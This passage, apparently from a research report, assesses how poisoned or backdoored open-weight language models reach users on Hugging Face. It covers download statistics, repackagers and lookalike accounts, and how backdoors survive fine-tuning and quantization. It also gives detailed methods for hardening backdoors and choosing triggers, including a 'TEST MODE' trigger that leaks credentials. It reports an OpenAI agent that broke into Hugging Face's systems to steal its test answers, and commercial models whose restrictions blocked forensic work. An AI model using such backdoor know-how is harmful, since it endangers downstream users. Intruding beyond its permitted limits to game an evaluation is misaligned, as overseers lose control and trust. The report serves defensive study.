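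Their main outside check is OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by various companies and measures how much text each model handles. The two sources agree well by country, since both show Chinese models overtaking American ones in the summer of 2025. They can disagree badly about individual models. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025, handled 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter by January 2026 without a matching rise in downloads. OpenRouter's figures are also limited, because they covered only the ten most-used open models each month. Still, a correlation across popular models and whole countries gives little reason to trust the download count of one obscure upload.

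PoisonGPT had about 40 downloads, so Longpre and colleagues would have excluded it. They set their 200-download threshold to avoid counting automatic processes and models that few people other than the developer use.

### Forty downloads of PoisonGPT

Suppose anyway that each of PoisonGPT's 40 downloads came from a different person, and that Mithril's chief executive was right that all of them knew about the false fact. Let p be the long-run share of downloads by people who do not know. If the downloads are independent, the chance that 40 in a row include no such person is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

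(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

So even on the most favourable reading, the figure is compatible with up to about 7% of downloads being unwitting, or roughly one in 14. (Dividing 3 by the number of downloads gives nearly the same answer, 7.5%, and is a handy shortcut when a sample contains no cases.)

Even this bound is weak, because it rests on assumptions about what the downloaders knew, which nobody observed. Huynh told Vice what he believed about them, but he could not check this from the public download counter. If one of the 40 was fooled, the upper bound rises to about 11%.

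The 40 downloads may also have come from far fewer than 40 people. Huynh and Hardouin's post includes a command that loads the model from the fake "EleuterAI" account and runs the hate-speech benchmark on it. Any reader who ran the command while the account was up could have added to the count, and so could Mithril's own staff. If the downloads came from ten people, all of whom knew, the bound would be 26%.

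The warning on PoisonGPT's page may also have lowered the share of unwitting downloads. Some people may have left after reading it. An attacker would be unlikely to include a warning and so might have fooled them.

Estimating exposure requires knowing what fraction of the people looking for the real GPT-J-6B ended up with the fake. The biggest problem with using the share of PoisonGPT's downloads that were unwitting is that it doesn't measure this. Suppose 100,000 people downloaded the real model during those days, and two others mistyped the name and got the poisoned one. About one person in 50,000 would have got the fake by mistake. If 38 curious readers of Mithril's post also downloaded the fake, the unwitting share of its downloads would be 5%. Without the publicity, it would be 100%, with the same two victims. The share therefore depends heavily on how much attention the demonstration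 attracted, even though the danger to someone looking for GPT-J-6B stays the same.

A person who downloads a poisoned model by mistake may delete it an hour later. A study of unwitting adoption would have to follow people from their search for a model to what they did with the file, and a download counter doesn't record the search or the use.

### A poisoned dataset with 2,400 downloads

A much larger number comes from a blog post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months* (2026). Its writer says they uploaded a dataset (a collection of examples for training models) in October 2025, with 1,000 harmless pieces of Python code and 50 that would teach a model to write code with a hidden flaw. The dataset was supposedly downloaded 2,400 times before the writer reported it in April 2026 and Hugging Face removed it.

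The story may be true, but it should not count as evidence. The post has no named author, and a site called Vechron carried the same text. The dataset is gone, and the only picture of it is an AI-generated mockup, according to the post's own caption. Hugging Face appears not to have confirmed any of the story. The writer also complains of finding no way to view sample rows before downloading, which is odd because Hugging Face shows a preview on many dataset pages.

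Even if every other detail were true, the post would be wrong to speak of 2,400 people. Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to *Datasets Download Stats*, it counts all the files fetched from one IP address within five minutes as one download. A dataset with hundreds of files therefore doesn't count hundreds of times, but a program that reloaded the data once a day would still have added about 180 downloads over six months.

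Download counts also don't measure how many models were poisoned. For that to happen, someone would have had to train a model on the data, and the model would have had to learn the flaw. The 50 bad examples make up almost 5% of the dataset, but they would be only about 0.05% of the training data if a developer mixed the dataset with 100,000 other examples. For the flaw to have any effect, someone would then have had to use the model to write the right kind of code with the trigger present. The writer admits not knowing whether any of this happened.

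The post has one good idea for identifying models trained on the poisoned examples. Its writer says the examples all mentioned a particular GitHub username, which such a model might then produce. The post reports no model doing so and describes no systematic search. A researcher with a confirmed dataset could look for public models whose makers list it as training data, and test each for both the username and the flaw. That would miss private models, but it would count models affected by the poisoned data, which the figure of 2,400 downloads does not measure.

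## How people find models and how far they rely on official publishers

Most models on Hugging Face get almost no attention. For *Learning From the Best* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues listed all 2.67 million public models on the hub in February 2026. They excluded models less than 180 days old, which had had little time to find an audience, and repositories smaller than 300 MiB, which often contain no model files. Of the remaining 967,002 models, only 66,909 (6.9%) had two or more likes.

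Those are poor odds for an attacker who uploads a poisoned model under a new account and waits. Uploading more models would improve them. If each of 50 uploads had an independent 6.9% chance of reaching two likes, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.931⁵⁰, or about 97%. But two likes are little evidence that people use a model, and an attacker could add both from fake accounts.

The 6.9% describes repositories, so it does not give the chance that a given user comes across a given upload. Many of the 900,000 are presumably experiments or backups that their makers never expected anyone else to use. An attacker who tries to attract users would probably do better than the 6.9% suggests.

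Likes can also understate use. Among the 66,909 models, the rank correlation between likes and monthly downloads was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Quantized models made up 14.7% of the most-liked group and 31.1% of the least-liked group, but the difference almost vanished when Wu and colleagues grouped models by downloads. They suggest that people download a quantized model as a convenient version of one they already know, without bothering to like it. A poisoned quantized model could therefore have a fair number of users but few likes.

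### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues compared the top 10% of the 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, ranked once by downloads and once by likes, and left out the 10% in between to sharpen the contrast. Of the 31 features they measured, the length of the model card (the documentation on a model's page) differed most. The median card had 451 words in the most-downloaded group and 234 in the least-downloaded. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers.

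These differences are small. The researchers measured them with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(popular model has more) − P(unpopular model has more)

When models were grouped by downloads, δ for card length was 0.296. Ignoring ties, this means that if one popular and one unpopular model are picked at random, the popular one has the longer card (1 + 0.296)/2 ≈ 65% of the time, compared with 50% if length and popularity were unrelated.

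Combining features works better. The researchers trained a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, on 26 of the features. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time. But when used to classify each model as most-downloaded or not, it found only 44% of the most-downloaded models, and about four in ten of the models it labeled most-downloaded were not.

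An attacker can copy nearly all of this. A language model can write a 450-word card in seconds, and pasting in the official publisher's card also brings its code examples and its link to the genuine paper. But the study shows only an association, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and they note that they did not fully account for the uploader's reputation. A famous laboratory may write long cards but get its downloads because it is famous, in which case copying its card would bring an attacker few downloads.

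A model can be popular without a model card. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* that the ninth most downloaded model on the hub, a version of the language model SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had none.

Wu and colleagues also dropped every model with fewer than two likes before making the comparison, which is a bigger problem for estimating exposure. Their results therefore describe what separates well-known models from little-known ones only once both have at least two likes. They don't explain how a model first gets noticed, which is where an attacker with a new account would have to start. Researchers could study this by uploading harmless copies of one model under several new accounts, varying the model cards and names, and counting how many different people downloaded each.

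### How engineers chose models in 2023

Jiang and colleagues asked 12 engineers how they chose models, at a time when the hub had about 63,000. The engineers described similar routines. They decided whether an existing model would do, searched the hub for a suitable design, and picked a few candidates. They then usually retrained the candidates on their own data, compared the results, and deployed the best model.

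They commonly chose models from big technology companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they expected those companies to have cleaned their training data carefully. Almost all also considered popularity important, and most used it to choose a model because they saw it as a sign of community trust. One engineer thought a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good starting point.

Choosing a model because others have downloaded it is reasonable for one engineer, but less so when everyone does it. Very few people may have examined a model with a high download count. Popular models also appear higher when users sort the hub's listings by downloads or likes, which makes them more popular still.

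Ten of the 12 engineers complained about missing details and nine about models that performed worse than advertised, but only three raised security or privacy risks. The other nine didn't mention these risks when they talked about their difficulties, but they might still have heeded a warning.

These interviews are now mainly of historical interest because the hub has grown about 40-fold since. The researchers also recruited from the hub's most prolific uploaders. The 12 participants had each contributed between 4 and 2,500 models, and they probably know the hub much better than the average user. Most of them retrained models for their own tasks, and only one described using quantized models. Someone who wants a ready-made chat model that fits on a laptop faces a different choice, often among repackagers that the interviews barely covered.

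### Official publishers and repackagers

If people share the engineers' preference for big companies and mostly download models from the organisations that trained them, a poisoned upload from an unknown account should matter very little.

Older download data fit this picture fairly well. Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads from their records and found that company accounts had 69.2% of downloads up to 2022. By 2025 that share had fallen to 37.0%, while individual users' share had risen from 16.5% to 38.7% and community groups' share from almost nothing to 9.6%.

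The leading accounts changed too. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the repackager lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads, more than the official accounts of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen models (4.6%) combined. Two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, had 5.4% and 2.6%. Longpre and colleagues put the three repackagers' combined share at over 22%, though their individual figures add up to 24.4%.

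Many people do not get their models from the official publisher. It is much harder to tell how many language-model users this applies to, because the figures cover every kind of model on the hub, including image generators and object-recognition models. Models that generate text had only 20.3% of downloads in 2025. Companies had 37.0% of downloads overall, which could mean all of the text-generation downloads and about 21% of the rest, or none of them and about 46% of the rest. Neither extreme is plausible, but the overall share does not rule out anything in between.

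A model's official publisher is whoever trained it, which could be a company, a university, or a hobbyist who wanted a model that draws in a particular style. A company can also repackage someone else's model without being its official publisher. Part of the fall from 69.2% to 37.0% must reflect the growing number of individuals who make their own models, especially for images. Users who download those models from their makers are still using the official source.

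The success of repackagers is also weak evidence that an unknown account could attract many downloads. The account lmstudio-community shares its name with LM Studio, a desktop program for running language models, and many of its downloads presumably came from people who picked a model inside the program without comparing accounts. An attacker who opened a new account could not expect any of that traffic. The figures do show that many people rely on a few intermediaries they have probably never thought about. An attacker who broke into lmstudio-community's account might reach more people than one who broke into DeepSeek's.

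The reassuring argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an average upload from a stranger will find many users. But a large share of downloads come from accounts other than the official publisher's, so the argument gives little reason to think that the publisher's own care and security protect most users.

### Copies of uncensored models

The best evidence on how far copies spread comes from an unusual group of models that hobbyists call uncensored. AI companies generally train their models to refuse harmful requests, and hobbyists remove this training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original.

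The number of copies per original varies a lot. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of these, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about 1.9 copies each.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest, mradermacher, made 2,905, or 36%. It uses a semi-automated system and takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far. An unknown attacker might be able to exploit this by uploading a poisoned model with some attractive feature and asking a repackager to convert it. If an honest repackager agreed and the backdoor survived the conversion, the poisoned copy would appear under an account that many users already trust, and the repackager might not know about the backdoor.

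Copies also make a poisoned model harder to withdraw. Hugging Face had only one repository to disable when it withdrew PoisonGPT, but a model that others had copied would remain available from their accounts. 10a Labs emphasise this persistence, though their data include a partial counterexample. Triangle104, the second-largest repackager, had made 936 of the copies, and its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. When a few accounts make most of the copies, removing one account can eliminate many of them.

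The figure of 2.4 should not be applied to models in general. A company that trains its model to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to offer an uncensored version, so people who want one usually have to trust a third party. Someone who wants an ordinary Qwen model can download it from Alibaba. The figure also counts copies, some of which may have no users.

10a Labs came closer to measuring use by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. The introductory documentation for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own online library, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powered 30% of the applications. The researchers attribute this mainly to its place in Ollama's library, where developers can install it with one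 command.

These developers seem to have done little searching among millions of uploads to find a model. The timing of the growth in applications fits this, since it began to accelerate in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured. A tool that made it much easier to uncensor models appeared only that November, after which production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. This order of events does not prove that Ollama caused the growth, but it suggests that a poisoned model in a popular program's library would reach many more developers than hundreds of poisoned uploads that nobody had made easy to install.

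### Lookalike names and new copies

An attacker with no existing reputation can use a lookalike name, as Mithril did with PoisonGPT. In 2023 Hugging Face offered to verify organisations that could show they controlled a web domain, but Jiang and colleagues found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) had been verified. A missing badge was therefore almost no help in spotting a fake account.

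Users can reach a fake repository without mistyping a name. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reported that the fake OpenAI repository, whose download count HiddenLayer suspected of being inflated, topped Hugging Face's list of trending models in May 2026. It contained malicious code rather than a weight backdoor, but a visitor would have found either the same way, by seeing a familiar name at the top of a list. The attackers had apparently avoided the obscurity that keeps most uploads from reaching users, which makes the lookalike route more dangerous than PoisonGPT's forty-odd downloads suggest. But a high ranking also attracts security researchers, which is a particular disadvantage for a weight backdoor that needs weeks or months to encounter its trigger.

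An attacker can poison a popular model, compress it and upload it without impersonating anyone, using an ordinary account name and an accurate description of everything except the backdoor. But the attacker has to compete with established repackagers, because anyone who wants a smaller version can usually get one from an account with a long history and thousands of other models.

An attacker could take advantage of the period just after a model's release. Jiang and colleagues warned that every new leading model creates gaps, because people soon want versions of it that nobody has published yet. In the first hours there may be few quantized copies, and an impatient user may take whatever is available. Semi-automated repackagers probably close these gaps quickly for popular models. The gaps may last longer for unusual models, but fewer people are waiting for those.

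An organisation can avoid both routes by letting staff download models only from a short list of accounts, with the addresses copied from the official publishers' websites. Avoiding them is harder for a hobbyist who needs quantized models. Using only established repackagers removes most of the danger from new accounts, but the hobbyist still depends on the repackagers' judgement and security.

### Compromised accounts and the July 2026 intrusion

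An attacker who alters a trusted repository can reach even people who chose the model months earlier, because a program that checks for updates when it starts may download the altered files. Developers can prevent this by specifying a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the repository, before the files are altered.

Attackers can get into trusted repositories through leaked write tokens (passwords that programs use to upload files) or by registering an account name that its previous owner has given up. They can also target an organisation's members. Jiang and colleagues found that anyone with write permission in an organisation could change any of its models, so the security of them all depended on the most careless member.

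This could matter for large community repackagers. According to 10a Labs, mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers, has about 4,000 members. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of them had write permission for everything and that each had a one in 10,000 chance of losing control of their account in a given year. The chance of at least one loss that year would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving fewer people write permission.

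Compromising the hub itself would be more serious still, and in July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset. When the hub automatically processed it, the dataset exploited two flaws to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face attributed the operation to an autonomous AI agent but did not yet know which model the agent used.

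The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the site). It was still working out whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data. It had "verified" that its own published software was clean, which is a stronger claim. Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker than checking every file to confirm that it is unchanged, particularly on a site with over two million models.

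Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. By then the company knew that the agent came from OpenAI, which had been testing the agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face concluded that the agent had broken in to steal the answers to its test, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agent had accessed five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. Hugging Face now reported that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

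That conclusion is probably correct. Investigators had recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, and an agent looking for test answers had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model. Hugging Face has an interest in reassuring its users, but it also brought in outside forensic specialists and published many embarrassing details.

The incident shows that an intruder could get well inside the hub. It doesn't show that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped an attempt to alter models, because the agent wasn't trying to alter them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post based on the companies' reports, says the agent obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code or published packages. The post mentions these permissions alongside the company's own source code, which is separate from the repositories that hold users'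 models, so it remains uncertain whether the agent could have replaced a popular model's weights.

The investigation is also a small example of a careful organisation relying on a downloaded model. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safety restrictions blocked much of the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The address it gave, `zai-org/GLM-5.2`, belongs to Z.ai's official account. Using the official source would have protected Hugging Face from a lookalike or a poisoned copy, but not if someone had compromised Z.ai's account or the intruder had altered the hub's own copy of the weights.

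A rough calculation shows how much the three routes could differ in reach. Suppose again that 100,000 people want a certain model and a lookalike catches two of them. A new repackaged copy that attracts one person in 1,000 would reach 100. If downloads are spread evenly over 30 days, an attacker who replaces the official files for two and a half days, about as long as the agent was inside Hugging Face's systems, would reach roughly 8,300, not counting programs that update automatically.

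All the inputs except the two and a half days are invented. The calculation also assumes that the attacker succeeds, which is much less certain with an official account than with a new upload. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of getting into the account, the expected number falls from 8,300 to 83, slightly below the figure for the repackaged copy. A failed attempt may also alert the publisher, whereas an upload that people ignore takes almost no effort and can stay online.

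## What users check, and whether a backdoor survives into use

A user who has chosen a model can still reject it before relying on it. The easiest check is the model's Hugging Face page, which shows the results of several security scanners. Many developers don't look at these results, or they see a warning and use the model anyway.

### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and found 3,757 (22.1%), with 21,313 occurrences across 5,040 repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces, and developers had trained 419 further models from 136 of the flagged ones.

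The researchers' main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when opened. It had 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared 594 times in 449 repositories. 82 Spaces used it, and it had 24 descendants, only four of which had moved to the safetensors format. Activepieces, an open-source automation tool, refers to the model in its Hugging Face plugin, so people who use the plugin may rely on the model without having seen its page.

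None of this makes the model malicious. Nguyen and colleagues refer at one point to "confirmed malicious artifacts", but they don't describe this file doing anything harmful. The flagged model that occurs most often (976 times, in 350 repositories) is a tiny one with random weights that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. The one with the most descendants is YOLO11, an object-recognition model that the company Ultralytics trained and published on its own account.

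Most of the flags seem to concern how a file loads. Nguyen and colleagues examined the code that used 289 of the flagged models. Of these models, 237 had warnings about loading and 59 had warnings about operations that run while the model is in use (a few had both). None had a warning about a backdoor, but Protect AI's backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's design, so a backdoor in the weights would probably not have triggered one.

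A reference in code also doesn't mean anyone ran the model. Only 817 of the 5,040 repositories had a non-test Python file that the researchers could analyze more closely. The others may mention a model only in a test, a list or another programming language. Some of the code may be older than the warning.

In those 817 repositories, the researchers searched for recurring patterns in how programs handle a flagged model's name. No pattern included a check of where the model came from or whether its file was the intended one. They also found 533 places where a program could open a flagged file unsafely. In 272 of these, the loading command offered no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had left the safeguard out or switched it off. (Leaving it out matters less if the installed version of the software applies it by default.)

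The lack of checks is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it would miss a precaution that few developers take. The researchers also removed nearly all literal text from the code except the model's name, so code with a commit hash typed into the loading command would probably have looked the same as code without one.

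The study is good evidence that developers often use a model despite a warning. It also shows that an account without a famous name can attract many users, since lxyuan appears to be one person. But nobody established that any of the widely used models was poisoned, so the study is not evidence that developers adopt poisoned models from strangers.

### Confidence in scans and safety labels

Scanning may also make people less careful. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, surveyed 62 people without telling them the study was about security. Of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, 39 (74%) said a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading a shared model. A random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 84%, and the uncertainty here is greater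 because the researchers recruited through social media and direct contacts. People who feel more comfortable may also still check the models they load.

The participants also rated their comfort with short programs on a scale from 1 to 10. Two of the programs used Keras, a machine-learning library, and differed only in whether an option called `safe_mode` was on. Turning it on raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number of people worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The researchers had found ways to run malicious code with the option on.

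Hugging Face's own labels can be wrong for both malicious and harmless files. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded several test models. Hugging Face gave two malicious files the overall label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported their format, and it labelled harmless models with a particular kind of custom layer "Unsafe". False alarms give developers some reason to ignore warnings. Even a correct "Safe" label may mean only that a file runs no malware, since the poisoned chat templates passed every scan.

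Developers worry about malicious code, but it is often not their first concern. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, read more than 600 online discussions about models that need their own code to load. To use such a model, a developer typically has to set an option called `trust_remote_code`, which lets the uploader's code run on the developer's machine. Some developers refused to set it or looked for ways around it. Others thought the option only allowed the software to read a description of the model, and many posts were complaints that a model wouldn't load.

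People who post about a setting are often having trouble with it, so the discussions can't show what share of developers misunderstand it. The discussions also cover only code, and a developer who thinks hard about `trust_remote_code` may never have considered that the weights could be backdoored.

### Survival through further training

Even if a poisoned model passes these checks, its backdoor still has to survive until someone uses the model. Researchers measure this by the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor works.

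Many developers fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. This changes the weights and may erase a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. When their agent read a comment containing the words "TEST MODE", it sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights after fine-tuning on harmless examples. A later round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for fixing bugs, left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

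Even a low rate can be dangerous if the agent encounters the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter independently has a 7% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak in ten encounters is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

An attacker can also prepare the backdoor to survive. Let L be a measure of how unlikely the model is to give the attacker's chosen response to the trigger, so that a low L means a strong backdoor. One small step of harmless training changes it roughly as follows:

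L after ≈ L before − η (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the step size, and the gradients g_b and g_c point in the directions in which the backdoor's error and the ordinary task's error rise fastest. The developer's training moves the weights against g_c. This strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so that their dot product is positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions.

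Zhan and colleagues used this to harden their backdoors before release. They strengthened the initial link between trigger and response, and adjusted the weights so that the product became positive on their own harmless examples, without needing the developer's data. On the 7-billion-weight model, attack success after both rounds of training rose from 20% to 76%. The gains were smaller on the 3-billion model (7% to 22%) and the 30-billion model (8% to 36%).

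The largest model also became much worse at solving the test problems. It solved 101 of 300 before the researchers added any backdoor and 20 afterwards. Anyone who compared it with the original would probably notice, so users' checks would often catch this backdoor even though it could survive fine-tuning. The 7-billion model had solved none of the problems to begin with, so its score couldn't fall. A more skilful attacker might avoid the damage, but the experiment doesn't show that.

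Other experiments found that survival depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested three small models with at most 1.5 billion weights. After a round of clean training, a simple backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 4% on one model and from 46% to zero on another, but was still 70% on the smallest. A trigger chosen to make the gradients agree still worked 100% of the time on all three. Backdoors made by editing the weights directly, much as Mithril did for PoisonGPT, worked only 49% to 69% of the time before the clean training but mostly kept that rate afterward.

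*MetaBackdoor* (2026), whose trigger was the length of the input, reports that the attack success rate fell to about 40% after fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that success rates stayed above 90% after they trained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples. The results may differ because of the triggers, the tasks or the type of clean training. In one *Malice in Agentland* test, only 70 of the 5,000 examples in the largest clean dataset came from the agent's own task, which may have helped the backdoor survive. But the backdoor also survived in a web-browsing test where the clean examples came from the same source as the poisoned ones.

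A developer who suspects a backdoor can train a model to remove it without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known backdoor in a model and then trained the model to ignore it. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the training then removed nearly all the rest. This is promising, but the main experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model, and few people would go to this trouble unless they already suspected a backdoor.

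Fine-tuning therefore gives a developer some accidental protection against a carelessly made backdoor, but much less against one designed to survive further training. Someone who downloads a finished chat model and runs it unchanged gets no such protection.

### Quantization and new instructions

That person is more likely to use a quantized model. Quantization rounds every weight, so it could destroy a backdoor that depends on small changes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that simulated 4-bit rounding removed the attacker's exact output in every case tested, but only three of the models in the main rounding test had produced that output before rounding.

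The simulation was also cruder than the methods people normally use. It rounded every weight in a table to a multiple of a single step, which was one seventh of the table's largest weight. If the largest weight were 0.7, the step would be 0.1, and an attacker's change to another weight from 0.01 to 0.04 would be lost because both values round to zero. Formats such as GGUF usually set a separate step for each small block of weights. In a block whose largest weight was 0.07, the step would be about 0.01 and the same change would survive.

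*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports mixed results on whether backdoors survive 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. The researchers had AI agents write backdoors directly into the weights of models that interpret images. One backdoor, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made in a content filter, still worked every time at both precisions, and the filter's ordinary answers hardly changed. In the other content filters, quantization removed the backdoor but also ruined the model, although the unaltered versions still worked normally after quantization. A user would discard the ruined models, which gives some protection but not reliable protection.

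*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested defences of a kind developed for image classifiers and found that backdoors kept working more than 90% of the time at every precision. The evidence on language models in the formats people download is more limited than one might expect from the number of papers.

Quantization can even activate a backdoor. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes earlier attacks, including some that work with GGUF, in which the full-precision model behaves well and the quantized copy does not. An attacker could upload such a model, let people test it, and wait for an honest repackager to quantize it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found in tests that such backdoors could stay hidden in the original file. The effect was weak on one translation model, and the attack lowered quality scores enough that a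 strict check might detect it. Users should still test the quantized file they intend to run, because a clean result on the original may not apply to it.

A deployer's own system prompt may also interfere with a backdoor, but there is much less evidence on this. *BEAT* (2025) tested a backdoored agent whose trigger was an object in its surroundings, such as a vase. The backdoor still succeeded 65.9% of the time after another model reworded the system prompt. But the reworded prompt kept the original meaning, whereas a company building a customer-service assistant would write something quite different.

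*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) tested backdoors on data that the attacker had not seen when planting them, which is closer to an unknown deployment. A Bible-style trigger worked at least 97% of the time on all four models. This suggests that backdoors can work on unfamiliar inputs, though not necessarily with unfamiliar instructions.

Defenders face this uncertainty too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a clean test in a chat window can't certify a model for use in a different system, with its own tools, memory and documents, because some triggers may exist only there.

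### Choosing a trigger

The attacker has to decide how common the trigger should be. A rare trigger is likely to escape testing but may never appear in use, while a tester will probably encounter a common one before users do.

Let q be the chance that an ordinary input contains the trigger. Suppose that a user tests the model on T inputs and then uses it on U similar ones, that the backdoor always works, and that a tester would notice it. The attacker's chance of getting past the tests and then having the backdoor fire at least once is

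(1 − q)ᵀ × [1 − (1 − q)ᵁ]

The table uses 1,000 tests and compares a light user with a heavy one. The middle row is based on the word "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) gives the word's relative frequency in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, as 0.000042, or about one in 24,000. The table uses this figure as the chance that a given input contains the word.

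| How often the trigger appears | Escapes 1,000 tests | Fires within 1,000 uses | Fires within 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 24,000 | 96% | 4% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

For the heavy user, the middle trigger gives the attacker about a 94% chance of success, close to the best any frequency could achieve. The trade-off is therefore a weak defence for an organisation that processes far more inputs than it tests. It protects light users much better. If a user tests as many inputs as they process in use, the attacker's chance of success is at most 25%.

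Real backdoors also fire when the exact trigger is absent, which makes them easier to catch. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often this happened on 5,000 ordinary requests. Backdoors with one-word triggers fired on about 1% of requests, and those with two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. At 0.3%, a test of 1,000 requests would have a 95% chance of setting the backdoor off at least once. But a tester who read only the agent's answers might not notice, because this backdoor leaked data through the agent's tools.

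*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. A backdoor may therefore fire more often than its planted trigger word appears.

The choice of trigger also affects how well the backdoor works. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), short, unusual strings such as "cf" worked reliably and stayed hidden. The common word "here" set off the backdoor on ordinary inputs, while longer phrases stayed hidden but could be less effective. Boisvert and colleagues found that meaningless triggers were harder to teach. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a natural-looking trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time.

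Some attacks are designed to make the trigger appear, so that they don't depend on a user happening to type it. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the trigger appears in the model's own answer. The researchers preferred "dormant" to "petrichor" because "dormant" is rare in general conversation but can come up naturally in answers to questions about volcanoes or unused bank accounts. *The Invitation Trap* (2026) describes a backdoor that is triggered when the user accepts an offer from the model. Its overall success rate is the chance that the user accepts, multiplied by the chance that the attack then works. The researchers estimated the chance of acceptance with simulated users, so it is uncertain how often real people would accept.

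The simplest way to avoid the trade-off is for the attacker to supply the trigger. An attacker can send an email from the domain that BadSeek trusts, or put the "TEST MODE" comment in a public code repository and wait for an agent to read it. The trigger can then be so rare that no ordinary test would contain it. But the attacker must get text into the model's input, which is much easier with an agent that reads email or public code than with a chatbot on someone's laptop.

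## Experiments and attacks that did reach victims

The PoisonGPT and BadSeek demonstrations could not show whether a stranger had used the models. Researchers who study ordinary software had already solved a similar problem by publishing harmless packages that sent a short message to a server whenever a computer ran them.

### Lookalike software packages

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by typing a short command that includes the package's name, much as they download models. One popular Python package is called "requests". Anyone who types "reqeusts" by mistake gets an error message, unless somebody has registered a package under that name.

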